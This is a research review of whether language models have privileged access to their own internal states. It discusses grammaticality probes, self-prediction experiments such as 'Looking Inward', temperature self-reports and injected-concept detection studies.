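A probe shows that the hidden states contain information about a property, but not that the model uses that information, let alone uses it to answer questions. The MIT group found that probes restricted to a small random selection of neurons (single numbers within the hidden states) still detected grammaticality well above chance. If a signal is spread that widely, a probe will find it almost anywhere, whether or not later computation depends on it there.

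G. and Lindsey could decode both surprise and the model's uncertainty about the next token from its hidden states. Pushing the hidden states along the curve that tracked uncertainty barely changed how uncertain the model's output was, but pushing them along the curve for surprise did change it.

A signal that influences a model's output may still play no part in what the model reports. Surprise would be a good clue that someone else wrote part of a response, since another author's words would be less predictable to the model. G. and Lindsey tested whether the model's verdicts about authorship relied on this clue. They split the effect of replacing the stored data into a part that ran through the signals for surprise and uncertainty and a part that did not. Passing on only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while passing on only the second reproduced the full effect. So in this task,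 the model had a relevant signal that affected its predictions, but its verdict changed by another route. Its judgments of sentences could also bypass such signals.

Li and Kim probed the final layer, but attention cannot carry that layer's output to later token positions. Any grammaticality signal that reaches the answer must therefore come from earlier layers. The MIT group's probes worked best about one third to two thirds of the way through the layers, where attention can carry the hidden states to later positions. A model could thus compare two sentences by attending to their full stops and taking a grammaticality signal from each, which would require much less computation than reconstructing their string probabilities.

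To test whether a model actually does this, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) did so for a different kind of judgment. Generics are statements about a whole category, such as "Lions have manes". People accept that sentence although lionesses have no manes, yet they reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. The researchers asked models to rate the acceptability of such sentences from −3 to +3 and looked for the considerations that influenced the ratings.

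In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, researchers located a direction in the hidden states for each consideration, such as how factually accurate the statement is. They then pushed the hidden state along that direction while the model read the question about acceptability. A standard push towards "accurate" raised the rating by 0.59 to 2.50 points, depending on the model. A push of the same size in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11 points.

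This result could arise if the direction merely encoded a tendency to write higher numbers. To guard against this, Abassy and colleagues intervened before the instruction that specifies the answer format. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the hidden state could not yet contain information about the format. They also included a direction for claiming too much, which should lower acceptability, and it did in all six models.

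Even a successful push can exaggerate how much a signal matters. The models' ratings showed almost no sign of depending on whether a property was striking, as in "Mosquitoes carry malaria". Yet a strong push along the direction for strikingness raised the ratings by 0.22 to 0.51 points. Abassy and colleagues therefore also replaced sentences' values along a direction with values from other sentences. These more realistic changes moved the rating by at most 0.07 points for strikingness and up to 1.8 for factual accuracy.

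Neither study of grammaticality probes includes an intervention like this on a model's answers. Li and Kim say it is unknown how a sentence ends up on one side or the other. Their results also leave open whether the grammaticality signal influences string probability. If it does, it would be a common source of a model's answers and its probabilities.

### Judgments when both sentences are grammatical

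Pasternak's experiments on emphasis concern judgments that a model could not make from a grammaticality signal alone. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" are both grammatical, but only the first is a natural answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" Other pairs among his 282 involved words such as "only", "too" and "usually", or corrections such as "Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt".

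The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had between 600 million and 35 billion parameters. To compare the string probabilities of the two sentences in a pair, he placed each one in the model's own reply. He also asked the models to choose between the sentences, with the question worded two ways, or to say yes or no to one sentence at a time. He presented each pair with eight ways of marking stress, including capitals, bold and italics.

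The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model got the top score, 95.3%, when asked to choose between the two sentences. It scored 91.7% with the other wording of the question. The next two largest Gemma 4 models also did far better with one of the wordings than by string probability. In the Qwen3.5 family, only the 27-billion-parameter model did better by choosing than by string probability, and its lead was smaller.

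Stress on a noun sounds more natural than stress on "the" in almost any context, so a model might score well without using the context. To check, Pasternak reran the pairs without the context. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, but far below their results with context, so most of their success depended on relating the sentence to its context.

Pasternak argues that the string probabilities are weak because models rarely put words in capitals or bold unless something in the conversation calls for it. This makes both sentences improbable as replies, which can hide the smaller difference from where the stress falls. Choosing between sentences already in the prompt largely avoids this problem.

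He tested this explanation by marking emphasis with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". As he had predicted, accuracy fell more for string probabilities, and this difference held up in a statistical analysis that allowed for each method's accuracy with ordinary marks. String probabilities still performed above chance in every model, so the models had learned something about emphasis that extends to marks they had presumably never seen.

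Having the sentence in the prompt is not enough to make the model's judgments accurate. The yes-or-no questions also include it, yet they were the least accurate method with ordinary marks and were close to chance with the invented ones. Pasternak suggests that a direct comparison helps by making clear what the model has to judge, though he allows that better wording might improve the yes-or-no results.

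### Three ways to explain the judgments

A model might judge sentences by applying facts it has learned about language, much as a student applies a rule from a grammar book. This explanation fits Song and colleagues' results well. Two near-identical models have learned the same facts, so one model's answers would match its own probabilities no better than they match the other model's. It also explains why large models do better, since they remember more facts and are better at applying them.

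This explanation fits the invented marks less well, since no grammar book explains where to put "$:#". But a model could first infer that the symbols indicate emphasis and then apply a rule it has learned, for example that the answer to a question carries the stress. Accurate answers can't rule this out. Neither can the use of technical sentences in BLiMP, because, as Li and Kim note, a model's training data may include linguistics papers, possibly even the one that introduced BLiMP.

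A cleaner test would be to train a model on text with all discussion of grammar removed. Like the imaginary model Hu and colleagues describe, it might fail only because it didn't understand the question. Experimenters could avoid this by showing it examples of good and bad sentences instead of using grammatical terms. If it could then judge constructions the examples didn't cover, learned facts about grammar could not explain its judgments.

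Pasternak prefers the alternative that a model's answers test something like comprehension, while string probabilities test something like production. In people these are partly separate skills, and many learners understand a language better than they speak it. A transformer has no separate parts for the two, since it computes a prediction at every position, whether it is processing a prompt or generating a reply. But while the output head turns the final layer's hidden states into predictions, attention passes information from the lower layers to later positions. Through training, the model could learn to pass on information that helps it interpret the rest of a text but has little effect on its prediction of the next word.

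This reading fits the experiments on emphasis best, because the models had to relate a sentence to its context and did so more accurately when they didn't have to produce the sentence. It is also rather loose, because almost any difference between answers and probabilities could count as a difference between comprehension and production. The poor results on yes-or-no questions also show that a model's comprehension, if that is the right word, depends heavily on how the question is asked.

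The remaining possibility is that the model bases its answer on the grammaticality signal that the probes detect. This is the most specific of the three explanations, and it would account for several findings. The signal distinguishes good sentences from bad ones, is only loosely related to probability, and becomes clearer in larger models. Answers based on it could therefore be accurate and still correlate weakly with string probability. If near-identical models have nearly the same signal, there would also be no same-model effect.

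The main weakness of this explanation is that no experiment connects the signal to the answers. In the MIT group's models, the answers were less accurate than the probes, so those models at least did not make full use of the signal. The signal also cannot explain the judgments about emphasis, where both sentences are grammatical, unless it changes with the context. Li and Kim tested it only on sentences without context, as did the MIT group.

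The explanations can also be combined. A grammaticality signal available to later positions through attention would be part of what Pasternak calls comprehension, and a model might use it for ordinary sentences but use learned rules for unusual ones. For simple minimal pairs, reading out the signal seems at least as plausible as using learned facts, because the signal is already present by the end of each sentence and the model would only have to compare two values. But the verdicts about authorship show that a model can fail to use a signal even when using it would be easy.

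The method that Abassy and colleagues used on generics could settle part of this. While a model reads the question about the keys, researchers could swap the two sentences' positions along the grammaticality direction and leave the rest of their hidden states unchanged. The model's answer should tend to switch if it reads out the signal, and mostly stay the same if it applies a rule about plural subjects. Making the same change while the model processes each sentence by itself would show whether string probabilities also depend on the signal.

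## Why do other experiments find that models predict themselves best?

Several experiments have found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Most compared a model with very different systems, so similarity could explain the advantage. Binder and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment, reported in *Looking Inward*, and also trained the models for the task. Their detailed results still suggest that a model asked to predict an answer works out what it would answer itself, even after training on another model's answers.

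### The second letter of "Togo"

Suppose a model reads the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and answers "Togo". The list follows no obvious rule, so another model might well answer "Mali". In a separate conversation, Binder and colleagues repeat the prompt after the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and ask the model for the second character of its response. The correct reply is "o" for this model, but "a" for a model that would answer "Mali".

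They asked for a property of the answer rather than the answer itself, because a model could give the answer by ignoring the surrounding question and continuing the quoted prompt. Other properties included the first word of the answer, whether a number was even, and whether the model had chosen the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers recorded a model's answers to six kinds of prompt, such as unfinished Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries or colours. They turned these answers into about 30,000 hypothetical questions with correct replies and trained the finished model further on them, which is called fine-tuning. They then tested it on six other kinds of prompt, including lists of animals and unfinished stories, but asked about the same properties as in training.

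On the test prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. However, the untrained models refused to answer about half the hypothetical questions or answered them in the wrong form, and the researchers counted those replies as errors. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a greater willingness to answer.

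### A different model with the same information

Llama could have learned everything it needed to predict itself from the record of its own answers. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on an equally large record of Llama's answers. GPT-4o then predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy, well below Llama's 48.5%. When they reversed the roles, Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't come from one of them being more capable. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

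More training data did not close the gap. In a separate series of runs, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Another of their tests comes closer to the probabilities that Song and colleagues studied. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. To predict the second character of its answer perfectly, it should give "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The training included only each model's most likely answer, so a model could not have learned these proportions directly from that training. The researchers sampled 20 answers and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the frequencies.

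For second characters, Llama's average error was 23.0 points before training, 8.7 after training on its own record, and 21.3 after training on another model's record. GPT-4o had a similar advantage on all four properties tested. Llama's results were mixed, and on ethical choices another model predicted it better than it predicted itself. Still, the trained models' replies often carried information about their own probabilities, at least for short answers.

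### How much could similarity explain?

Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, and that the models needed fine-tuning to show an advantage. The first objection is serious because Binder and colleagues deliberately compared models that behaved differently. Their checks on capability and the amount of training data do not address similarity.

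A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the choice of comparison model could matter. Suppose Llama works out its own answer and reads off the right property 40% of the time, and otherwise guesses with a 15% success rate. It will be right 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 49% of the time. Suppose GPT-4o does the same with its own answer, which has the same property as Llama's 55% of the time. It will predict Llama correctly 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 31% of the time. A seed variant of Llama that used the same method, and whose answers shared the property 95% of the time, would score 47%. Replacing GPT-4o with the seed variant would shrink Llama's advantage from 18 points to 2, even though Llama predicts itself in the same way in both comparisons.

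An appendix to *Looking Inward* has data relevant to this account. It compares every model's predictions with every model's actual behaviour, including models trained to predict another model. The table shows how often each trained model's predictions matched the behaviour of the model it was trained to predict, and how often they matched its own behaviour.

| Model making the predictions | Record it learned | Match with the model in the record | Match with its own behaviour |
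|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | its own | – | 50% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | its own | – | 52% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 42% | 53% |
| Llama 70B | its own | – | 49% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 37% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 | its own | – | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 32% | 41% |
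| GPT-3.5 | Llama 70B | 30% | 38% |

In all nine cases where a model was trained on another model's behaviour, its predictions matched its own behaviour better than the other model's. After Llama was trained on roughly 30,000 facts about GPT-3.5, its predictions matched its own behaviour almost as well as if it had been trained on facts about itself. Training seems to have taught the models more about how to answer hypothetical questions than about any particular model.

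This also makes GPT-4o a poor stand-in for a neutral observer of Llama. The prompts always addressed the model as "you", and GPT-4o's own answers seem to have kept influencing its predictions. A program with no response tendencies of its own might have learned more from the same data.

The appendix also lets us compare close relatives, because it includes several versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama fine-tuned on different records. When a version was fine-tuned on another model's record, its own predictions matched its behaviour best. Another version of the same original model came next, 5 to 10 percentage points behind. GPT-3.5 is an exception, since GPT-4 predicted two of its versions as well as they predicted themselves. So closer relatives predict a model better, as Song and colleagues' account implies, but the model keeps a lead over them. We can't tell whether that lead is larger than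 we would expect from their similarity, because we don't know how often the relatives gave the same answers.

### When the behaviour changes

After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions among them. This changed GPT-4o's behaviour on other prompts too, and the researchers tested its predictions on prompts where its answers had changed.

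The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. For questions about ethical choices, which had only two possible replies, they matched the new behaviour 76% of the time. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more uniform and so easier to guess. After the researchers adjusted the test prompts to allow for this, the figure for ethical choices fell to 69%, but the overall result hardly changed.

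This is the paper's best reply to the objection about similarity. The old and new versions of GPT-4o were closely related, and the test used only items on which they differed. The result also held for GPT-4 but was weak for GPT-3.5.

But the fine-tuning could have changed the predictions and the behaviour together, without any introspection. The hypothetical question contains the original prompt, so if a model has learned to answer that prompt differently, the new answer may also become more likely in its reply to the question. An experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests that this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to produce randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its reply. The model became better at predicting which word it would produce, even though it had not been trained on questions about itself.

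One could test whether GPT-4o had special access to the change by giving the same 1,000 answers from Claude to a model trained on GPT-4o's past behaviour. If that model's predictions shifted just as accurately, the advantage would have come from the new training data. Without this comparison, the experiment shows that GPT-4o's predictions changed along with its behaviour, but not that only GPT-4o could have made them.

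### Predicting an answer by starting to produce it

Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict themselves by self-simulation. For example, a model might be given the fragment "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of its response would be. Its earlier layers might continue the fragment with something like "Fuji", and its later layers might extract the "u". Both steps could happen in a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through the model's layers.

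The mechanism is plausible because a model predicts the next word at the end of the quoted prompt anyway, and attention can carry a partly formed version of that prediction to later positions. The model would then need only one more step to turn the predicted word into the requested property.

The models' successes and failures fit this explanation. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 63.2% of the time but the third word only 8.8%. Llama's figures were 67.3% and 6.2%. The first word is available as soon as the model has processed the prompt, but the third depends on two words it has not yet produced.

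Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the property depended on a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be positive. They had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on a record of Llama's behavior, reached 76.5%.

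The training did not improve the models' general knowledge of themselves. On a broad test of what models know about their own situation, GPT-4o trained to predict itself scored about the same as a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction. It improved clearly on one part of the test, which was similar to its training because it involved predicting tokens. It showed no clear improvement at coordinating with copies of itself.

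Self-simulation would give a model privileged access, since Llama can run Llama's computation and GPT-4o cannot. It is less clear whether self-simulation counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues regard privileged access as insufficient, so by their standard, continuing a quoted prompt and reading off a letter would need some further feature to qualify.

Lindsey makes a related distinction in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and attributes better self-prediction to a model's use of its own learned abstractions. A model might produce "Togo" internally because that seems the natural continuation, and then report an "o", without representing that "Togo" is what it would say. The models trained on another model's record fit this description well, because they kept producing their own answers even though training had rewarded them for giving the other model's.

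One way to separate the two would be to ask a trained model the same hypothetical question about itself and about a named model that behaves differently. If it gave its own answer both times, the word "you" in the original question would have made little difference. If it did so only when asked about itself, it would at least be distinguishing its own behaviour from the other model's.

### Self-prediction without training

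Naphade and colleagues tested whether models have an advantage without special training. Besides predicting a particular word of a reply, the tasks in their Introspect-Bench test models in three other ways:

- A model predicts the decision it would reach on an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step.
- It picks out which of several differently worded prompts led to a given reply.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

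Across models, self-prediction beat prediction by others, and chance would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. But the researchers say in the main text that they averaged over all the other models, while a caption refers to an average of the best-scoring ones. The average of all the others would be much easier to beat because it includes models that are poor at the tasks.

The researchers chose tasks on which models give varied responses so that a model could not succeed by repeating an answer every model gives. This is sensible, but it also favours self-prediction, because the more the models' responses differ, the worse an outsider will do if it uses its own response as a guide. The game of clues has the same problem, since a copy of the model shares all the associations that led to the clues. The game is also too easy to reveal much, since nearly every model guesses more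 than 90% of the words.

The ethical dilemmas provide their most interesting evidence, since a model cannot tell from its next word alone what it will decide after a page of reasoning. They found that GPT-5.2's prediction of how it would decide after reasoning was, on average, closer to its eventual decision than its usual immediate verdict was. They take this as proof that models have access to their own long-term behaviour.

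A less demanding explanation is that asking a model to predict the result of careful reasoning may make it consider the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to the reasoned one. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B for a prediction, its attention in one layer spread over more of the dilemma than when they asked for a verdict. Substituting this broader pattern into the run that produced the immediate verdict accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. The researchers suggest that the broader attention leads to a more careful analysis. A different model given the same request might benefit just as much.

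### Whether a model knows that it will be right

A model might have less information about the words it will produce than about its chances of answering correctly. Ashuach and colleagues looked for information about correctness in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on either its own hidden states or another model's.

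Probes usually predicted a model's success just as well from another model's hidden states as from its own, probably because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Gemma's hidden states predicted its success on factual questions better than other models' did, but they also predicted the other models' success better than any third model's did. This suggests that Gemma's hidden states were more informative in general.

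The results changed when the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, the probes reading a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no such advantage for mathematics. The factual advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and grew in later layers. One would expect these results if the advantage depends on whether a model retrieves a particular fact, while any competent model can detect how difficult a mathematical problem is.

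The advantage was small even for facts. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding one larger, stronger comparison model, Qwen3-32B, weakened the result. Models' own hidden states then had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the three factual datasets. On the third, only one of the four models still had a significant advantage.

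Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In training, a sign that Gemma will succeed is evidence that Llama will too. On the disputed questions, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right, so the same sign misleads the probe. The gap therefore probably exaggerates how much Llama's hidden states add. It is still evidence that models carry some information specific to their own success, because otherwise the outside probe would not be misled.

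These results come from probes, so they don't show that a model can use the information when deciding what to do. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report posted on the discussion site LessWrong, tests this with a game. A model can either answer a difficult question or pass it to a teammate whose ability it has seen. If it recognises the questions it would get wrong, it should pass those on and answer the rest.

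Most of the models did so better than chance, but not reliably. The correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had answered correctly in an earlier test was never above 0.32. Models can use visible signs of difficulty, such as the length of a question, but some of the correlation remained after the researchers controlled for several of these signs. They did not check whether another model's choices would have predicted success equally well. Models often find the same questions difficult, and this could account for much of the result.

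### Whether a model knows what it is about to say

Another game in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* is closer to the hypothetical questions about Togo. A model answers a multiple-choice question. In a new conversation that does not show its answer, the researchers tell it the answer was wrong and ask it to choose a different one. To change its answer deliberately, the model has to work out what it would have chosen.

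A model may also change its answer because the prompt is worded differently. To account for this, the researchers added a condition in which they told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. They then measured how much more often the model changed its answer when told it was wrong, as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model changes 10% of its answers after a lost response and 30% when told it was wrong (invented figures), the score is (30 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 22%. Perfect self-prediction would give 100%.

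Several models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better, but even the best changed their answers only about a quarter as often as they should have. When the four models whose probabilities were available changed an answer, they switched to their original second choice 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three remaining options. GPT-4.1 gave the clearest evidence because it also became more certain of its new choice, whereas merely adding randomness would have made it less certain.

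A model could produce this pattern by avoiding whichever option looks most obviously right, without considering that it had chosen that option. A different model using the same strategy might avoid the first model's original answer nearly as often. The game compares each model only with its own behaviour in the other condition, so it measures a limited ability to anticipate an answer but does not test for privileged access.

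### What accounts for the disagreement

The choice of comparison model probably explains most of the conflict. Llama and GPT-4o answer many open prompts differently, so Llama has a large advantage in predicting itself even if it uses its own computation imperfectly. The OLMo seed variants in Song and colleagues' study were so alike that, by the earlier calculation, even a model that used its own probabilities would predict itself only slightly better than another variant would. The large advantage in one study is therefore compatible with the lack of a visible advantage in the other.

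Training models to predict their own behaviour also matters. In the appendix to *Looking Inward*, GPT-4o's predictions without this training matched its own behaviour 31% of the time and Llama's 30%. GPT-4's matched its own 22% of the time and GPT-4o's 20%, while GPT-3.5's matched the behaviour of each of the other three models better than its own. Only Llama had a clear lead, with 30% for itself and 24% for the next closest model. Song and colleagues did not use this training, so the two studies disagree much less on this point than their main conclusions suggest. Introspect-Bench shows that a measurable advantage over very different models can appear without training, but it does not show that the advantage would remain against a nearly identical model.

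The difference in what the models had to predict could explain the grammar result, but not the result for word prediction. To report a preference between two sentences, a model has to compare how probable it finds text that someone else supplied, whereas predicting the first letters of an answer requires only the continuation it has already begun to compute. But Song and colleagues also asked models which of two words was more likely to come next, which requires nearly the same information as predicting the first letters, and found no same-model effect there either.

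Model size is a weaker explanation. Llama 3.1 70B had a large advantage in predicting itself, but Song and colleagues found no same-model effect among models of that size or larger. However, they had no seed variants to compare at those sizes. GPT-3.5 did have almost no advantage, and Binder and colleagues suspect that it was not capable enough for the two-step reasoning involved. The newest models in Introspect-Bench might also have abilities that the models of 2024 lacked.

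Researchers could combine the two designs by training two OLMo seed variants to predict one variant's answers, then testing both on prompts that the two answer differently. If the variant that gave the answers predicted them clearly better, and the result reversed when both were trained on the other variant's answers, similarity between the models could not explain the advantage. Researchers could then give the trained models Song and colleagues' sentence test to see whether learning to predict short answers also helps a model report which of two sentences it gives a higher probability.

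## What counts as self-access, and do models have it to other internal states?

Language models can sometimes report a disturbance in their own hidden states that no reader could detect from the text. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. The most permissive definition requires only that the state helped cause an accurate report. Others require the model to have information that an outsider could not get as easily, or to represent the state as an internal state. No experiment has clearly shown the latter. The best evidence that models have information outsiders lack comes from disturbances that researchers create, not from preferences between sentences.

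### Three definitions

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give a permissive definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They do not require privileged access, since many philosophers and psychologists, including Nisbett and Wilson, have doubted that even people have it.

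Comșa and Shanahan applied the definition to Google's Gemini models. One model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. It had no way of reading aloud, and they concluded that it was probably imitating how human writers describe their work. Another model wrote a sentence about elephants and correctly judged whether its temperature setting, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. They accepted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence's style and the model had inferred the temperature from that style.

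In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Hu, Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman object that this definition is too permissive. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, and she correctly reports that she has a fever. Her report satisfies the definition because the fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but few people would call it introspection. Comșa and Shanahan could reply that the thermometer is outside the patient, whereas the model used its own words, but those words are just as public. Hiding them in a private monologue would make little difference, because anyone could give the model the same prompt and examine what it wrote.

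Song, Lederman and their co-authors instead compare the system with an outsider. They count a process as introspection if it reveals the system's internal states more reliably than a third party "without special knowledge of the situation" could with the same amount of computation or less. The patient fails this test because anyone in the room can read the thermometer as well as she can. If she woke up feeling feverish, she might pass, since other people would have to examine her to find out.

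Singh and colleagues agree that introspection requires an advantage over outside observers, but they also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of the state itself. They imagine a model in which tampering makes a hidden state unusually large, and a simple rule produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the size passes a threshold. The report would be accurate, and outsiders who saw only the text could not match it. But the rule might not represent the model's state, just as the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature without representing it.

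By this standard, a feverish patient who mutters "hot" as a reflex is not introspecting. She comes closer if she notices that she feels feverish and uses this to decide whether to stay at home. Singh and colleagues would be more convinced that a model was introspecting if its signal responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and the model used that signal to hedge its answers. They admit that they have no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

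### Applying the definitions to sentence judgments

Suppose a model outputs the claim that it is more likely to produce "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" than the version with "is". If the claim came from grammar guides, it fails even the permissive definition, because the model's probabilities did not influence it. It also fails if a grammaticality signal inside the model shaped both the claim and the probabilities, because the probabilities still would not have caused the claim.

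A model could satisfy the permissive definition by writing a continuation of "The keys to the cabinet" and then reporting which verb it had written. Its probabilities would have influenced the report through the chosen verb. But as in the thermometer example, anyone who read the continuation could give the same report.

The definition based on computational cost is harder to apply because the answer depends on who the third party is. With an open model, an experimenter can run the two sentences through the model and get their exact string probabilities. This takes less computation than asking the model about them, because the prompt contains instructions as well as both sentences. If the experimenter counts as a third party, a model could never introspect on its string probabilities, because no answer can be more reliable than the exact figures. The phrase "without special knowledge of the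 situation" may be meant to exclude someone who has the model's parameters, but this isn't explicit in the definition.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer definition. Under it, a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can access that quantity because its internal states encode it, and if an observer who knows only the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover it. Song and colleagues' comparison of near-identical models fits this definition better, because the second model has the sentences but not the first model's hidden states.

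Second-order computation would be the hardest requirement to meet. A model that used its grammaticality signal would be using a hidden state that represents something about the sentence. To meet Singh and colleagues' requirement, it would need to represent something about its own processing, for example that it had assigned "is" a low probability.

### The temperature experiments

For each token that might come next, a model computes a score, *z*. The program that generates text turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature, *T*:

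P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's ordinary probabilities unchanged. In the invented example about the keys, "are" is 5 times as probable as "is" at a temperature of 1, 25 times at 0.5, and only about 2.2 times at 2. Text therefore becomes less predictable as the temperature rises, because the model picks unlikely words more often.

Comșa and Shanahan presented a few examples and did not measure how often Gemini was right. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* measured accuracy in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, and varied the temperature from 0 to 2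 in steps of 0.1.

All four models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after writing a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. The topic mattered less, but three of them answered "high" more often for imaginary creatures than for elephants. The models seem to have judged how creative the sentence was, which depended more on the request than on the temperature.

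The researchers then showed each sentence in a new prompt to the model that had written it and to the other three models, and compared their judgments with these self-reports. They used only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Accuracy was no better than chance in any condition, and models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

One reason is that the temperature never enters the model's layers. The program applies it after the model has computed its scores, so it affects only the choice of words, which any reader can see. The model that wrote the sentence might still have an advantage if it could tell how improbable it had found each word, since many improbable words would suggest a high temperature. But the models appear to have relied on style instead. A model that always answers "high" for crazy sentences and "low" for factual ones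 will be right about half the time, whether it or another model wrote them, because each kind of sentence was requested equally often at high and low temperatures.

The results are good evidence that Comșa and Shanahan's procedure does not reliably reveal a model's temperature. They are weaker evidence against privileged access, because an advantage is hard to see when every model is at chance. The comparison also put self-reports at a disadvantage, because a model reported on itself in the same response as the sentence, and so at the same temperature, while the researchers set the temperature to 0 for the other judgments. If a model gives "high" a probability of 0.9 and "low" 0.1 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 reduces the probability of "high" to 0.75. High temperatures would therefore have made some self-reports wrong even if the model had favoured the right answer.

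### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect an internal state that leaves no trace in the prompt. He recorded their hidden states as they processed a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average hidden state for the same request with other words in place of "bread". Adding enough of the resulting pattern to a model's hidden states makes it talk about bread. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, added one of these patterns in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

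Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the best layer and strength. To count as a success, the model had to say that it detected a thought before naming the right concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from what it had already written. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

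Lindsey also checked whether injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found that they did not do so on unrelated questions it normally answered no. Injections might also have made the model more likely to mention the injected concept, such as bread, with claiming to detect a thought being the easiest way to do so. To test this, he changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. The model succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, about the same rate as before.

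These reports satisfy the permissive definition and give the model an advantage over anyone who has only the text. Lindsey's own definition also requires that the report come from an internal representation of the state, which is close to what Singh and colleagues require. He acknowledges that he did not show this directly. His indirect evidence is that an injected pattern for bread should push a model towards saying "bread", not "yes", so answering "yes" seems to require a further step.

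Another of his experiments comes closer to string probability. He asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually called the reply an accident. It more often answered that it had meant to say "bread" if he added the pattern for bread to the hidden states at the earlier sentence, but not if he added it after the reply.

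The model may therefore have compared the word with an earlier, partly formed prediction of what it would say, which would be access to something much like a next-word probability. But the injection could also have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that the word later looked like a reasonable reply. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on the earlier hidden states, but not that those states contain a stored intention or that the model can compare the probabilities of two sentences.

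### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

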